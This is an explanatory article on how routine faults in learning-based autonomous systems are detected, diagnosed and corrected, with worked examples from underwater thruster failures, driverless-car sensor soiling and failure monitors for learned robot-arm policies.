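# Routine faults in learning-based autonomous systems and how they are corrected

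## Faults, errors and failures, and what makes a fault routine

An autonomous system is a machine or program that observes its surroundings, chooses an action and carries it out without a person directing each step. Examples include driverless cars, underwater survey vehicles, robot arms and software agents built on language models. In a learning-based system, engineers train at least one part of this process on data instead of writing rules for it by hand. These systems regularly go wrong in ordinary use without being attacked, mostly in undramatic ways. For example, a thruster weakens, a camera gets dirty, or a software update makes a car handle some situation worse than before. The methods for finding and repairing such faults are older than machine learning, and so is the vocabulary, which comes from the study of dependable computing.

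### The chain from fault to failure

The usual definitions of failure, error and fault come from *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004). A failure is an event in which a system's service departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the established or presumed cause of an error. *A Survey on Failure Analysis and Fault Injection in AI Systems* (2024) applies the definition of failure to AI services, where both an unreachable server and a text with the wrong meaning count as failures.

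*Occluded nuScenes* (2025), a set of artificially obscured driving images, describes how mud splashes, dust and road debris build up on automotive lenses and gradually hide parts of the view. The dirt on a car's camera is a fault. It produces an error when the object detector, the learned program that finds and labels things in the picture, leaves a pedestrian standing behind the smear out of its list of objects. The fault and the error are both inside the car. The failure begins when the car holds its speed where it should have braked, and the collision is the consequence.

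Errors, the link between faults and failures, are easy to measure. *VALISENS* (2025) reports drives on a public test road with a clear lens, a broken one and one partly covered by a leaf. The detector was scored by mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines how many objects a detector finds with how many of its detections are real. The score fell from 0.65 with the clear lens to 0.54 with the broken one and 0.28 with the leaf.

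Many errors never become failures. A radar may detect the pedestrian whom the camera missed, or the car may be turning off the street anyway, so the error never affects its driving. But Avižienis and colleagues point out that this sort of redundancy can hide its own gradual loss. If the radar always compensates for a dirty camera lens, nobody cleans the lens, and the car is left with one working sensor without anyone knowing.

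The chain also repeats from one component to the next. The smeared picture is an external fault for the detector, and the detector's omission is in turn an external fault for the program that plans the car's path. Which one people call "the fault" therefore depends on where they draw the boundary of the system, and in practice they tend to draw it around the thing they can repair.

The standards use these words differently. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) follows a software-engineering standard in which an error can be a human mistake and a fault is its manifestation in the software, which nearly reverses the order. In *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026) explain that car makers also distinguish malfunctions, covered by ISO 26262, from equipment that works as built but is not good enough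 for the conditions, covered by ISO 21448. Mud on a working camera falls under ISO 21448 and, strictly speaking, is not a fault of the camera. Possenti, Cianca and colleagues call both faults because both corrupt the sensor's output. This broad usage is better for a study of repair, because the engineer starts from the bad output and does not yet know which kind of problem caused it.

### Where faults come from

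Hardware wears out or malfunctions. Radiation flips a bit in memory, or the laser in a lidar, a sensor that measures distance with reflected laser light, loses power and the sensor's range shrinks. The effect of a flipped bit depends on where it occurs. In *Analyzing and Improving Resilience and Robustness of Autonomous Systems*, Wan, Swaminathan and colleagues flipped single bits in the software of a simulated drone and found that mapping was less affected than planning and control. A corrupted cell in a map is surrounded by many correct ones, but a wrong number in the planner can send the drone on a detour.

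A computer that is working correctly can still receive bad input. Wan and colleagues added random noise to the drone's depth readings. When the noise had a standard deviation of half a metre, 99% of flights still succeeded. At two metres, 18% of flights failed and the average flight took 262 seconds instead of 124. Similarly, a language-model agent can receive wrong data from a tool such as a search service or a database.

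Conventional code remains a large source of trouble in systems that learn, because most of what surrounds the learned part is ordinary software. Its faults can lie dormant for months, too long for a week-long test to reveal them. *Robust AI*, a textbook chapter, quotes a 2015 warning from the US Federal Aviation Administration that if all four generator control units on a Boeing 787 had started together, they would all go into a protective mode at once after 248 days of continuous power, and the aircraft would lose its AC electrical power.

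Learned components add new kinds of faults. The training data may lack a situation that the system later meets, such as pedestrians with umbrellas at night. Conditions may change after training. The training signal, which is the number that training tries to minimize or maximize, may reward the wrong thing. *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* (2025) lists documented faulty models, including several with an unsuitable training signal and one with a training set of 13 examples. The best-known catalogue of such faults, by Humbatova and colleagues, has 92 types. According to *Real Faults in Deep Learning Fault Benchmarks* (2024), the catalogue's compilers read 1,059 forum posts and issue reports and interviewed 20 developers. *TopoMap* (2025) reports that the catalogue defines a deep-learning fault as an inadequacy caused by a human mistake in development or training.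 This definition fits changed conditions badly, because a model that a competent team trained on last year's roads can become inadequate when the city repaints its lanes, even though nobody has made a mistake.

Other faults belong to no single component. Suppose a camera delivers each picture 200 milliseconds late, which its specification allows, but the planner's designers assumed fresh pictures. Both components pass their own tests, and the car brakes late. Seegers, Kneissl and colleagues (2026), in *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses*, describe this problem in the driverless haulage trucks of Volvo Autonomous Solutions, where trouble that appears in the driving software may come from a sensor, a delay between modules, a wrong configuration value or an outside service. They cite an earlier study of 221 bugs in seven robot systems, in which failures often involved several communicating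 components even when the fix changed one file. Little guidance existed when Allsopp, Calford and colleagues (2021), in *Assuring the Integration of Autonomy*, classified the faults that arise when engineers join AI components to existing systems and to each other.

### What learning changes

When a conventional program produces a wrong output, an engineer can trace it back through the instructions and may find the faulty line. A neural network has no such line because its output depends on its weights, the numerical strengths of the connections between its units, and many weights contribute to any one answer. *Fault Localization in Deep Learning-based Software* (2024) points out that a wrong classification does not necessarily indicate a bug, since a statistical model is not expected to be right every time. One missed pedestrian is therefore weak evidence that the detector is faulty. The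 engineer has to look at rates, such as whether the detector misses more pedestrians at dusk than its test results predict.

Learned systems also lack a complete specification against which to judge their behaviour. *The Safety of Autonomy* (2024) observes that people can define the objectives they give autonomous systems only partially or implicitly. The instruction "Drive from York to London" leaves out nearly all the detail, which a human driver fills in. No document specifies how long a car should wait behind a parked van before it crosses the centre line. In 2004, Avižienis and colleagues acknowledged that people may dispute whether a failure has occurred, or recognise one only by its consequences, but they could treat this as a defect of particular specifications. For a learned driver, it is normal. The lack of a complete specification is also one reason learned components tend to fail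 silently. When a classifier mistakes a truck for sky, it keeps running, as *Robust AI* notes, and returns "sky" in the same format as any correct answer.

Repair is also riskier. An engineer who corrects one function in well-separated code can usually say which other functions depend on it. Retraining adjusts weights that many behaviours share, so a detector retrained to find umbrellas may become slightly worse at finding bicycles. This is a regression, a fault that a change introduces into behaviour that was previously correct. Regressions also occur in conventional software, but they are harder to find after retraining because engineers cannot narrow their checks to a few behaviours.

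### The same symptom with an attacker behind it

Someone can also smear a camera lens on purpose. *REVIVE* (2026) studies attacks that cover or soil one lens of a driverless car, and software that tries to restore the picture well enough for the object detector. When the restoration is doubtful, the car should rely on its other sensors, drive in a restricted mode or stop safely, as it would if the lens were muddy. The picture can look the same in both cases, so only the cause can distinguish a fault from an attack.

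Authors disagree on whether to group attacks with accidental faults. Avižienis and colleagues class an attack as a malicious external fault, and *Fault Diagnosis in Dynamical Systems* (Sheikhi, Gleizer and colleagues, 2026) also includes hidden manipulation in its definition. Wan and colleagues separate random faults from malicious ones, which makes more sense when discussing repair. A lens cleaned of mud stays clean until the next wet road, and past experience gives a fair idea of when that will be, whereas a vandal can come back the same night and choose the worst place to do damage.

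In *Differentiation Between Faults and Cyberattacks through Combined Analysis of Cyberspace Logs*, Ahsan, Wang and colleagues (2026) study electricity networks with many small sources, such as rooftop solar panels. An anomaly detector in these networks shows only that something is abnormal, and operators who mistake an attack for a fault respond to the wrong problem and leave the network more exposed. Physical measurements alone often cannot distinguish an attack from a fault, so Ahsan and colleagues propose reading them together with the software's logs.

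### Frequency and harm

A fault is routine if it occurs often enough, and does little enough harm each time, that engineers can learn about it by watching it happen. For example, a robot arm that drops one part in fifty will drop twenty a day if it makes a thousand picks. Each drop wastes a part or a few seconds. Engineers can compare the drops, and if a repair halves the rate, they will know within the week.

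This is not possible for severe failures. Avižienis and colleagues call a failure minor when its harm is about as large as the benefit of correct service, and catastrophic when the harm is orders of magnitude greater. They note that designers generally set a maximum acceptable probability for each level of severity. If that probability is very low, a system that meets it will produce almost no cases to study, even in a long test drive.

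A fault's frequency and harm vary independently, and the same fault can have different consequences. A dirty lens usually means the vehicle has to stop for cleaning, but it can also lead to a pedestrian's death. "Routine" describes the typical case, and handling that case well does not ensure that an operator can handle the worst one.

### The repair loop

Repair runs through five steps: detection, diagnosis, interim restriction, correction, and a check that the correction worked.

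Detection means noticing that something is wrong. Where engineers have an equation for the healthy machine, they can compute a residual, a signal that stays near zero as long as the machine obeys the equation. Sheikhi and colleagues give a small example. Let *u* be the command to a machine and *y* its measured output, and suppose that in health d*y*/d*t* + *y* = *u*. The residual is

*r* = d*y*/d*t* + *y* − *u*,

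which is zero for every command while the machine is sound. If it weakens and responds to only 80% of the command, then d*y*/d*t* + *y* = 0.8*u* and *r* = −0.2*u*. The residual is no longer zero, and its size even tells how much strength the machine has lost. Sensor noise blurs this in practice, so the alarm needs a threshold above zero. For most learned behaviour nobody has such an equation, and a monitor, a program that watches the running system and raises an alarm, has to work from examples of normal and failed runs.

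Diagnosis, or finding which component, step or change caused the problem, is often the slow part. Seegers and colleagues report that an investigation on the Volvo trucks may start from a ticket that records little more than an unexpected stop. Analyzing the logs requires a window of a few seconds, but the time on the ticket can be several minutes off because someone wrote it after the truck had stopped. The person who filed the ticket may add a theory, which sometimes reflects expert knowledge and is sometimes misleading. Seegers and colleagues gave this material to several language-model agents that worked separately, only one of which received the reporter's theory. On 12 past incidents, the agents' three best hypotheses included the faulty file in 10 cases, compared with 8 for a single agent, at about nine times the cost. Two human experts then judged the explanations. One accepted a top-three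 hypothesis in 9 cases and the other in 4. Twelve incidents from one company's code cannot establish much about the method, but the experts' disagreement is notable because both knew the actual fix when they judged the explanations.

During diagnosis, an operator can impose an interim restriction, which limits where, when or how the system runs. For example, the operator might keep a fleet with a lens problem off unlit roads. The restriction reduces harm but does not correct the fault.

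Correction removes the fault or its effect. The options include switching to a spare part, retrying a failed action, patching code, retraining a model and returning to an earlier version (a rollback). Some corrections fix a single occurrence, while others also handle recurrences. For example, wiping the lens repairs one car for a while, whereas a washer nozzle can clean the lens each time it gets dirty.

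In the last step, engineers need to confirm that the original problem is gone and rerun the tests that the system passed before, a check that Avižienis and colleagues call nonregression verification. It is hard to confirm that an intermittent fault is fixed, since a week without the problem may be due to the repair or to chance. Engineers can avoid the wait through fault injection, which means causing the fault on purpose in a test. Possenti and colleagues published 94 routines that corrupt recorded camera, lidar and radar data at four levels of severity, so that a team can test its fault detection without waiting for a real fault, such as mud on a sensor.

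### Missed alarms and false alarms

A monitor can go wrong by staying silent during a failure or by raising an alarm when nothing is the matter. How much an alarm is worth depends on both rates and also, less obviously, on how common failures are. Suppose 2% of a robot's runs fail, and a monitor catches 95% of the failures and raises a false alarm on 5% of the good runs. In 1,000 runs:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
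|---|---|---|---|
| Run fails | 19 | 1 | 20 |
| Run succeeds | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 68 | 932 | 1,000 |

Of 68 alarms, 19 are real, or about 28%. The monitor has a good catch rate and a good false-alarm rate, but nearly three out of four alarms are false because good runs outnumber bad ones by 49 to 1, so even a low false-alarm rate produces more false alarms than real ones. In general, with failure rate *p*, catch rate *c* and false-alarm rate *f*, the share of real alarms is *pc* / (*pc* + (1 − *p*)*f*). If the false-alarm rate fell to 1%, about two thirds of the alarms would be real. If instead the robot improved until only one run in a thousand failed, less than 2% of the same monitor's alarms would be real, and the staff would probably stop looking at them.

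Whether 28% is acceptable depends on the consequences of each kind of mistake. The monitor in the table raises about 2.6 false alarms for every failure it catches. That is acceptable if a false alarm means a ten-second pause and a missed failure means a broken arm, but not if the consequences are reversed. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) lets the operator of a car's object detector set how many false detections to accept for each avoided miss, and derives the decision rule from that number. The paper also notes that a miss cannot be observed at run time. Staff can check all 68 alarms and count the false ones, but the one missed failure is among 932 runs that nobody has a reason to inspect, so the 95% can come only from tests in which someone recorded how every run ended.

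## Underwater vehicles: fault records and recovery from a failing thruster

An autonomous underwater vehicle has to do much of the repair loop alone because its link to the surface is usually acoustic. *LASSA Architecture-Based Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control of Unmanned Underwater Vehicles* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports that such links carry kilobits per second, with long delays and gaps in coverage. An operator may learn of a weak thruster too late to do much about it during the dive, so the vehicle's own software has to notice the weakness, find the thruster and change how the vehicle steers.

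### What went wrong on Sentry's dives

Thierauf and Scheutz (2026), in *What Matters for Designing Reliable Systems*, reviewed reports from 445 deployments of Sentry, an autonomous vehicle that makes scientific dives. Two language models coded the written account of each dive, and the researchers resolved the models' disagreements. They counted any departure from the dive plan as a failure event, which is broader than the usual meaning of failure because it includes a dive that ran out of time because of someone else's schedule.

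| Outcome | Deployments | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No issue before, during or after the dive | 253 | 56.9% |
| Departure from the plan, mission completed | 168 | 37.8% |
| Mission aborted during the dive | 24 | 5.4% |

Sentry had at least one event on each of 192 deployments and still achieved its main scientific objectives on 168 of them (87.5%), so most of its troubles were routine. It is harder to judge how well the vehicle copes by itself, because Thierauf and Scheutz credit the recoveries to onboard autonomy or to the operators without counting the two separately.

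The paper describes each event by its cause, condition and effect, where the cause is software, hardware, the environment or a person. On Sentry's dives, a duplicate process kept a critical sensor's data from the navigation system, devices failed under pressure, the vehicle touched the seabed, and planners specified the wrong survey points. No single cause accounted for a majority of the events, although the paper gives no count for each.

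The condition describes when and how the trouble occurs. Most events were intermittent, such as a program that crashed and restarted automatically. More than one in five were constant, and these were generally the kind that forces an abort, such as the total loss of a sensor.

The effect is what the problem does to the mission. An abortive effect ends the mission. A deviative effect takes the vehicle off its path or past its target, but the vehicle can often correct this. With a degradative effect, nothing looks wrong yet. For example, a badly tuned controller may be draining battery power that the vehicle will need for the last hour of the dive.

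Thierauf and Scheutz want fault categories that the vehicle's own planning software can use during the dive. For that purpose, the available response matters more than which part is broken, though a list of broken parts would be enough for a workshop. For example, a sensor that goes dead in the middle of every dive may be flooding at depth, which is the more obvious explanation, and need a new housing. It may also have been configured to switch off after a fixed time, in which case only the setting needs to change. Similarly, if switching on one power channel always overloads the rest of the electrical system, a planner that has this link on record can leave the channel off and report to the operators which task it had to drop and why.

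The dive reports are better evidence for the categories than for the causal links. Thierauf and Scheutz acknowledge that identifying causes generally requires access to the running system, which a written report cannot provide. They have not yet built the monitoring and planning software that would use the scheme.

### From a residual to a weak thruster

One of their examples of a correctable deviation is a vehicle that drifts when it tries to go straight because a key thruster has failed. Control engineers have a standard way to handle this kind of fault. Within diagnosis, Sheikhi and colleagues distinguish isolation (finding the faulty component) from estimation (measuring how bad the fault is).

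Both steps use a residual, which here is the actual sensor reading *y* minus the reading *ŷ* that a model of the healthy vehicle predicts for the same command:

*r* = *y* − *ŷ*

Its size sets off the alarm, as before. With several sensors the residual has several components, and their pattern points to the faulty part.

A small example shows how. Li, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Tracking Error Based Fault Tolerant Scheme for Marine Vehicles with Thruster Redundancy*, use the most common arrangement of horizontal thrusters, with two at the front and two at the rear, all at an angle to the direction of travel. Let *P*₁ to *P*₄ be the forward pushes of the front right, front left, rear right and rear left thrusters. If the angle is 45°, the forward force *X*, the force to the right *Y* and the clockwise turning moment *N* are

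*X* = (*P*₁ + *P*₂ + *P*₃ + *P*₄) cos 45°

*Y* = (−*P*₁ + *P*₂ + *P*₃ − *P*₄) sin 45°

*N* = *l* (−*P*₁ + *P*₂ − *P*₃ + *P*₄)

Here *l* is the distance from the vehicle's centre to the line along which a thruster pushes. Li (2025), in *MCE-based Direct FTC Method for Dynamic Positioning of Underwater Vehicles*, gives it as 0.1888 metres for the BlueROV2 Heavy, a small commercial vehicle.

The vehicle starts from rest and commands 10 newtons from every thruster. The model predicts 28.3 N forward, nothing sideways and no turning. But the front right thruster delivers only 6 N. The motion sensors measure how the vehicle speeds up and turns, and from its known mass the program works out that the real forces are 25.5 N forward and 2.8 N to the right, with a clockwise moment of 0.76 newton-metres. The residual is the difference, and it would look different if another thruster were weak:

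| Thruster at 60% | Forward force | Sideways force | Turning moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front right | −2.8 N | +2.8 N | +0.76 N·m |
| Front left | −2.8 N | −2.8 N | −0.76 N·m |
| Rear right | −2.8 N | −2.8 N | +0.76 N·m |
| Rear left | −2.8 N | +2.8 N | −0.76 N·m |

The forward force drops by the same amount whichever thruster is faulty, so the drop shows that there is a fault but not where it is. The signs of the other two components identify the thruster. Dividing the size of the change, 2.8 N, by cos 45° gives an estimate of 4 N, which is 40% of the commanded push.

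If sensor noise and model errors require a threshold of 1 N on the forces, a thruster that has lost less than about 14% of its thrust will go unnoticed. Lowering the threshold would catch milder faults but cause more false alarms. Engineers can use data from healthy runs to set the threshold so that false alarms stay below a chosen rate, as they do for some robot-arm monitors.

Different faults can also produce the same pattern. If both front thrusters or both rear thrusters drop to 60%, the vehicle loses 5.7 N of forward force but neither drifts nor turns. A command to turn on the spot would distinguish the two faults, because a weak front pair and a weak rear pair would then push the vehicle sideways in opposite directions. Sheikhi and colleagues call this active diagnosis, which means using a deliberate input to make a fault easier to see.

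Li and colleagues skip the separate prediction and use the error that the steering program already computes, the gap between where the vehicle should be and where it is. Their residual combines the two position errors with the heading error:

*R* = √(*x*ₑ² + *y*ₑ² + *c*₁*ψ*ₑ²)

The constant *c*₁ sets the weight given to heading. The threshold includes an allowance for corners in the route, where even a healthy vehicle briefly strays. After an alarm, the program checks whether each error is growing or shrinking and compares the signs of these changes with a table of cases for each thruster. It then lowers its estimate of the suspected thruster's strength in steps until the residual falls below the threshold again. The steps must be far enough apart for the vehicle to respond; in simulation, the method worked with 5 seconds between steps and failed with 4.

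This method makes three strong assumptions: only one fault occurs at a time, it occurs after the vehicle has settled on its course, and there are no currents. Li later relaxed the first and third in a simulation of a vehicle holding its position. But a controller that can resist an unknown current also compensates for lost thrust, so the residual jumped when the fault occurred, then fell back below the threshold while the thruster was still weak. Li used this compensation to estimate the loss. If the controller's total demand stays about the same before and after the fault, the program can calculate how much thrust is missing, in as many as two thrusters at once.

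### A learned diagnosis and a check on it

Such a model takes effort to build, but a neural network can instead learn from examples how commands relate to symptoms. Stojcsics, Boursinos and colleagues (2021), in *Fault-Adaptive Autonomy in Systems with Learning-Enabled Components*, built an early system of this type for a simulated BlueROV2 with four horizontal and two vertical thrusters. Once a second, their network receives 13 numbers: the command to each thruster, each thruster's rotation speed and the commanded change of heading. It returns one of 22 classes. Each horizontal thruster has one class for severe degradation (efficiency below 50%) and four for mild degradation, in steps of ten percentage points from 50% to 90%. Another class covers the vertical thrusters, and the last indicates a healthy vehicle.

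The training data came from 349 simulated runs with known faults. On data held back from training, the network was right 92.6% of the time. This figure is probably too high, because the team shuffled the data points before splitting them, so neighbouring seconds of one run could end up in both the training and test sets. In 60 new missions with sharper turns, accuracy fell to 84.05%. At that rate, a vehicle that acted on every prediction would regularly shut down healthy thrusters.

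Stojcsics and colleagues therefore added a check on each diagnosis. A second network, trained to place examples of the same class close together, converts the 13 numbers into a point in an abstract space. The program divides the point's distance from the centre of the diagnosed class by its distance from the nearest other centre to get a strangeness score. A point 2 units from the first centre and 5 from the second scores 0.4. The diagnosis's credibility is the share of stored calibration examples that are at least as strange. If 300 of 1,000 examples score 0.4 or more, the credibility is 0.30. The program calculates the same share for every other class, and confidence is one minus the highest of these shares. If the highest is 0.02, the confidence is 0.98.

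The system uses a weighted sum of credibility and confidence to decide whether to accept a diagnosis. The team chose the weights that gave the fewest wrong acceptances on eight test sequences, which were 0.9 for credibility and −0.3 for confidence, with an acceptance threshold of −0.1. The example above scores 0.9 × 0.30 − 0.3 × 0.98, or about −0.02, and is accepted. With a credibility of 0.10, it would score about −0.20 and be rejected. The negative weight on confidence is odd, since the paper treats high confidence as a reason to accept a diagnosis. The weights may also suit those eight sequences better than new ones.

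On the 60 new missions, the check rejected 12.54% of the diagnoses and raised the catch rate from 84.05% to 98.37%. When the system instead used the network's own probability, with a threshold of 0.99, it rejected 81.24% of the diagnoses and the catch rate fell to 21.45%.

### Sharing out the thrust

Once the system accepts a diagnosis, it redistributes thrust among the thrusters. For a mild fault, it reduces the output of the thruster on the opposite side to match. A thruster at 63% efficiency falls in the 60–70% class, so the system sets the opposite thruster to 65%, the middle of that range. For a severe fault, such as a broken blade or a net in the propeller, it switches off both thrusters.

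In the example with a front right thruster at 60%, reducing the front left to 60% as well would remove the drift and the turn and leave 22.6 N of the original 28.3 N of forward force. Switching both off would leave 14.1 N. Li and colleagues' program instead divides the command to the weak thruster by that thruster's estimated strength, so a thruster at 60% receives 1.67 times the normal command and delivers the full 10 N. This maintains the vehicle's speed only while the thruster has power in reserve, and it works a damaged part harder.

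The 2021 system does not handle vertical thruster faults this way. Stojcsics and colleagues feared that weakening both vertical thrusters could leave the vehicle unable to surface, so the system applies an interim restriction instead of correcting the fault. It raises a warning, and if the warning persists, the vehicle ascends.

They tested the 20 horizontal fault classes in three missions each, with and without redistribution:

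| | Without redistribution | With redistribution |
|---|---|---|
| Unfinished missions, of 60 | 27 | 6 |
| Average distance from the planned path | 5.75 m | 1.99 m |
| Average time of finished missions | 90.55 s | 88.21 s |

The paper gives the second distance as 1.63 metres, about the same as for a healthy vehicle. But that average leaves out the two fault classes in which the vehicle never finished, while the 5.75 metres includes the unfinished missions. When both figures include all 20 classes, the second distance is 1.99 metres, still about a third of the 5.75 metres.

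All six unfinished missions involved a rear thruster at 41% efficiency. The network identified the faulty thruster every time, but with the rear pair off, the vehicle could not complete the course in the 150 seconds allowed, though it stayed closer to its path than before. Redistribution made almost no difference for three of the four thrusters at 86.5% efficiency, because the vehicle had managed well enough without it. These mild faults also took the longest to act on, about 4.6 seconds on average compared with 1.6 for the severe ones. Every severe test used a thruster at 41%, so the results don't show how the system would handle one that stopped completely.

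### Trials on the water

Stojcsics and colleagues planned to move their software from the simulator to a real BlueROV2, but the nearest later results come from other vehicles. *Sim-to-Real Transfer and Robustness Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning Control with Integrated Perception* (2026) reports field trials of a surface vessel that collects floating waste and is steered by a policy trained with reinforcement learning. When the right thruster lost 10% or 30% of its effectiveness, the vessel reached its target every time, though less efficiently. With a 50% loss, it could not turn clockwise sharply enough and missed the target on the first pass, then came around and reached it.

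A learned policy can tolerate a moderate loss of thrust, but a dead thruster is much harder to handle. *AquaWAM* (2026) compares two learned policies for underwater vehicles. With one thruster at half strength, the better policy completed 51 of 80 trials and the other completed 7. With one thruster dead, they completed 4 and 1 of 40 trials, respectively.

Chen and colleagues tested a different sort of recovery in a lake. They removed a vehicle's lower rudder before launch and let a language model plan a new route once the vehicle strayed. An alarm went off when the vehicle was more than 3 metres from its path for five readings in a row, and the language model then proposed widening the turns from a radius of 4 metres to 12 and halving the speed to 1 knot. A separate program checked the proposal against the lake's boundary, the speed limits and the tightest turn the vehicle could make without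 its rudder, about 10 metres. The proposal passed, and the vehicle finished its mission.

The test consisted of one run with the fault and one without, under easy conditions. Chen and colleagues had chosen the original 4-metre turn because the damaged vehicle could not make it, so detection was certain. The healthy vehicle strayed as far as 2.8 metres, only 20 centimetres short of triggering a false alarm. The planning software ran on shore and relied on a wireless link that covered the whole lake. A vehicle in deep water would not have such a link.

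### Faults outside the model and the training set

A residual compares the vehicle with a healthy version of itself, so it can react to a fault that nobody listed. Naming the fault is different, because the program can only choose among the patterns it has. *Privileged Critic Training Enables Sensor-Free Thruster Fault Adaptation in End-to-End RL* (2026), which deals with a floating robot, describes the thrust that a faulty unit applies as

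*u*ₐₚₚₗᵢₑ𝒹 = *s* · *u* + *δ*

where *u* is the command, *s* the remaining strength and *δ* a constant push that no one commanded. A weak thruster has *s* below 1 and a dead one has *s* = 0. A valve that jams open leaves *s* at 1 and makes *δ* positive, so that the thruster keeps pushing after the command to stop. Both Li's methods and the 2021 classes cover only a loss of strength.

If the front right thruster in the earlier example produced 4 N too much thrust, the residual would be +2.8 N forward, −2.8 N sideways and −0.76 N·m, which matches no row of the table. A program that works from such a table could report an unknown fault, but the 2021 network has to give one of its 22 answers, none of which fits. The trust check may reject the answer because the readings resemble nothing in the training data, but the system then treats the vehicle as healthy and changes nothing. That is reasonable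 for a momentary misreading, since a better diagnosis may come a second later. But if the fault is unfamiliar, the rejections may continue while the thruster pushes the vehicle off course. Two weak thrusters at once would cause the same problem, because every class describes a single fault.

External disturbances can also look like faults. Chen and colleagues simulated a steady cross-current of 0.3 metres per second, and after about 34 seconds it set off the same alarm as a steering fault. The language model proposed a constant rudder angle of about 11.5° against the current, and the vehicle reached its target. Redistributing thrust as if one side were weak might also have worked until the vehicle turned and the current came from another direction.

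Sentry's dives included many events that no thruster monitor would catch, from the duplicate process to the badly chosen survey points. Thierauf and Scheutz conclude that a system that checks only for hardware faults would miss a substantial share of failures. Adding fault classes one by one is slow, and the designer must anticipate each fault. *A Simulation Platform for AUV Fault Recovery* (2026) tries giving a language model general physics instead of a list of faults. The model receives reference material on buoyancy, drag, propulsion and five other subjects, with recorded sensor data and a report of the symptom, and must work out the cause. No sensor on the vehicle measures some of the possible causes, such as a shift in its weight, so the model can infer them only from how the vehicle moves.

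## Robot arms run by learned policies: detecting that a task is going wrong

The thruster monitors compare a vehicle's behavior with an equation for a healthy vehicle. Nobody has such an equation for folding a cloth or closing a box, and a robot arm can fail at either task even when every motor and sensor works. The fault is often in the policy, the learned function that turns observations into actions. Its training demonstrations may not have covered a box of this size or a chair at this angle, and the arm then jerks, stalls or smoothly carries out the wrong movement. A monitor has to detect this while the task is still running, sometimes without any recorded failures to learn from.

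### Several right answers

Many current policies are generative, meaning they sample actions at random from a learned range of plausible ones. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) tests monitors on a common type called a diffusion policy, which refines random numbers over 100 rounds into a short plan, or action chunk, of 16 movements. The robot carries out the first few movements, takes in a new observation and samples another plan. In one of Agia's simulated tasks, the robots carry out four movements from each plan at five per second, so they get a new plan every 0.8 seconds.

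Sampling lets a policy learn from people who do the same task in different ways. If half the demonstrators passed an obstacle on the left and half on the right, a policy that averaged them would steer the arm into the obstacle, whereas a generative policy samples a path around one side. Two plans sampled from the same observation may therefore differ greatly, and both can be correct.

Widely varying plans are an unreliable sign of trouble when a task has many valid solutions. In one such task, Agia found wide variation in successful and failed runs alike. In a box-closing task, a monitor that measured the spread of the plans caught only 26% of failures. Comparing the plan in progress with the next one also works badly, since the policy may have switched to a different valid solution. Agia tried a monitor that searched each new batch of plans for the one closest to the plan in progress, but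 with boxes of unfamiliar sizes it raised a false alarm on 73% of the successful runs.

### Sentinel: consistency and progress

Agia's own monitor, Sentinel, has two parts. The first, STAC (short for statistical measures of temporal action consistency), compares whole ranges of plans instead of single ones. Suppose the robot has a plan of 16 movements, carries out 4 and samples 16 more. The last 12 movements of the old plan and the first 12 of the new one cover the same stretch of time. At each replanning, STAC samples a batch of 32 or 256 plans, depending on the task, and measures how far the new batch differs from the old one over that stretch. One of its distance measures is

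*D* = mean *κ*(*a*, *a*′) + mean *κ*(*b*, *b*′) − 2 × mean *κ*(*a*, *b*)

where *a* and *a*′ are plans from the old batch and *b* and *b*′ are plans from the new one. The function *κ*(*x*, *y*) = exp(−‖*x* − *y*‖² / *β*) measures similarity. It is 1 for identical plans and close to 0 for very different ones, and *β* sets how quickly it falls.

In the obstacle example, suppose for simplicity that the similarity is 1 for two plans that pass on the same side and 0 for two that pass on opposite sides. If both batches are evenly split, two randomly chosen plans match half the time, and *D* = 0.5 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 0. The policy has not settled on a side, but it is consistent. If the old batch all goes left and the new one all goes right, *D* = 1 + 1 − 0 = 2. If the old batch is split and the new one all goes right, *D* = 0.5 + 1 − 1 = 0.5. A policy that is working properly also settles on one side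 as the arm nears the obstacle, so a distance above zero does not by itself indicate a fault.

STAC therefore adds up the distances over the run,

*η* = *D*₁ + *D*₂ + … + *D*ⱼ

and raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold *γ*. The sum can reveal a slight jitter that lasts for the whole run, which no single comparison would show.

Agia's explanation is that a plan contains an implicit forecast of where the arm and the objects will be a few movements later. When the forecast is right, each new plan resembles the last. In unfamiliar conditions the forecast is often wrong, so the plans keep changing. But the forecast has to reach far enough ahead to go wrong. In a simulated task where the robot pushes a T-shaped block onto a target, STAC caught 95% of failures when the robot made 8 movements between plans, 78% with 4 and 61% with 2.

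A policy can also fail while its successive plans agree with each other. In a simulated task of covering an object with a cloth, for example, the robots tend to let go of the cloth before they reach the object. The second part of Sentinel is meant to catch such failures. It sends the video so far to a vision-language model, which can answer questions about images, along with a description of the task, the time elapsed and the time limit. The model writes its own questions about the video, answers them, assesses the progress and ends with "ok" or "failure". The model needs the whole video so far. When Agia showed three such models only the latest picture of the box, they raised false alarms on at least 93% of successful runs, because a model that has not seen the lid open has trouble recognizing that it is closed.

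Agia caused failures by changing the size or position of the objects. Each cell below gives the share of failures caught, then the share of successful runs with a false alarm.

| Test | STAC | Vision-language model | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing a box, mostly erratic failures | 99% / 6% | 77% / 9% | 100% / 13% |
| Closing a box, mostly failures to progress | 65% / 3% | 88% / 11% | 96% / 14% |
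| Covering an object with a cloth | 12% / 7% | 79% / 16% | 82% / 20% |
| Pushing a chair under a table (real robot) | 80% / 10% | 90% / 0% | 100% / 10% |

Sentinel needs its second part because STAC alone missed 88% of the failures in the cloth task. But Sentinel raises an alarm whenever either part does, so the false alarms from both add up. In the first test, the vision-language model raised the catch rate by one percentage point and more than doubled the false alarms. On a robot that seldom fails, most alarms at such rates would be false. In the cloth task, Agia reduced the false alarms by taking a majority vote over three differently worded prompts, and the combined system caught 88% of failures with a false-alarm rate of 11%. The chair test had only ten failed and ten successful runs, so each run changes the catch rate or the false-alarm rate by ten percentage points.

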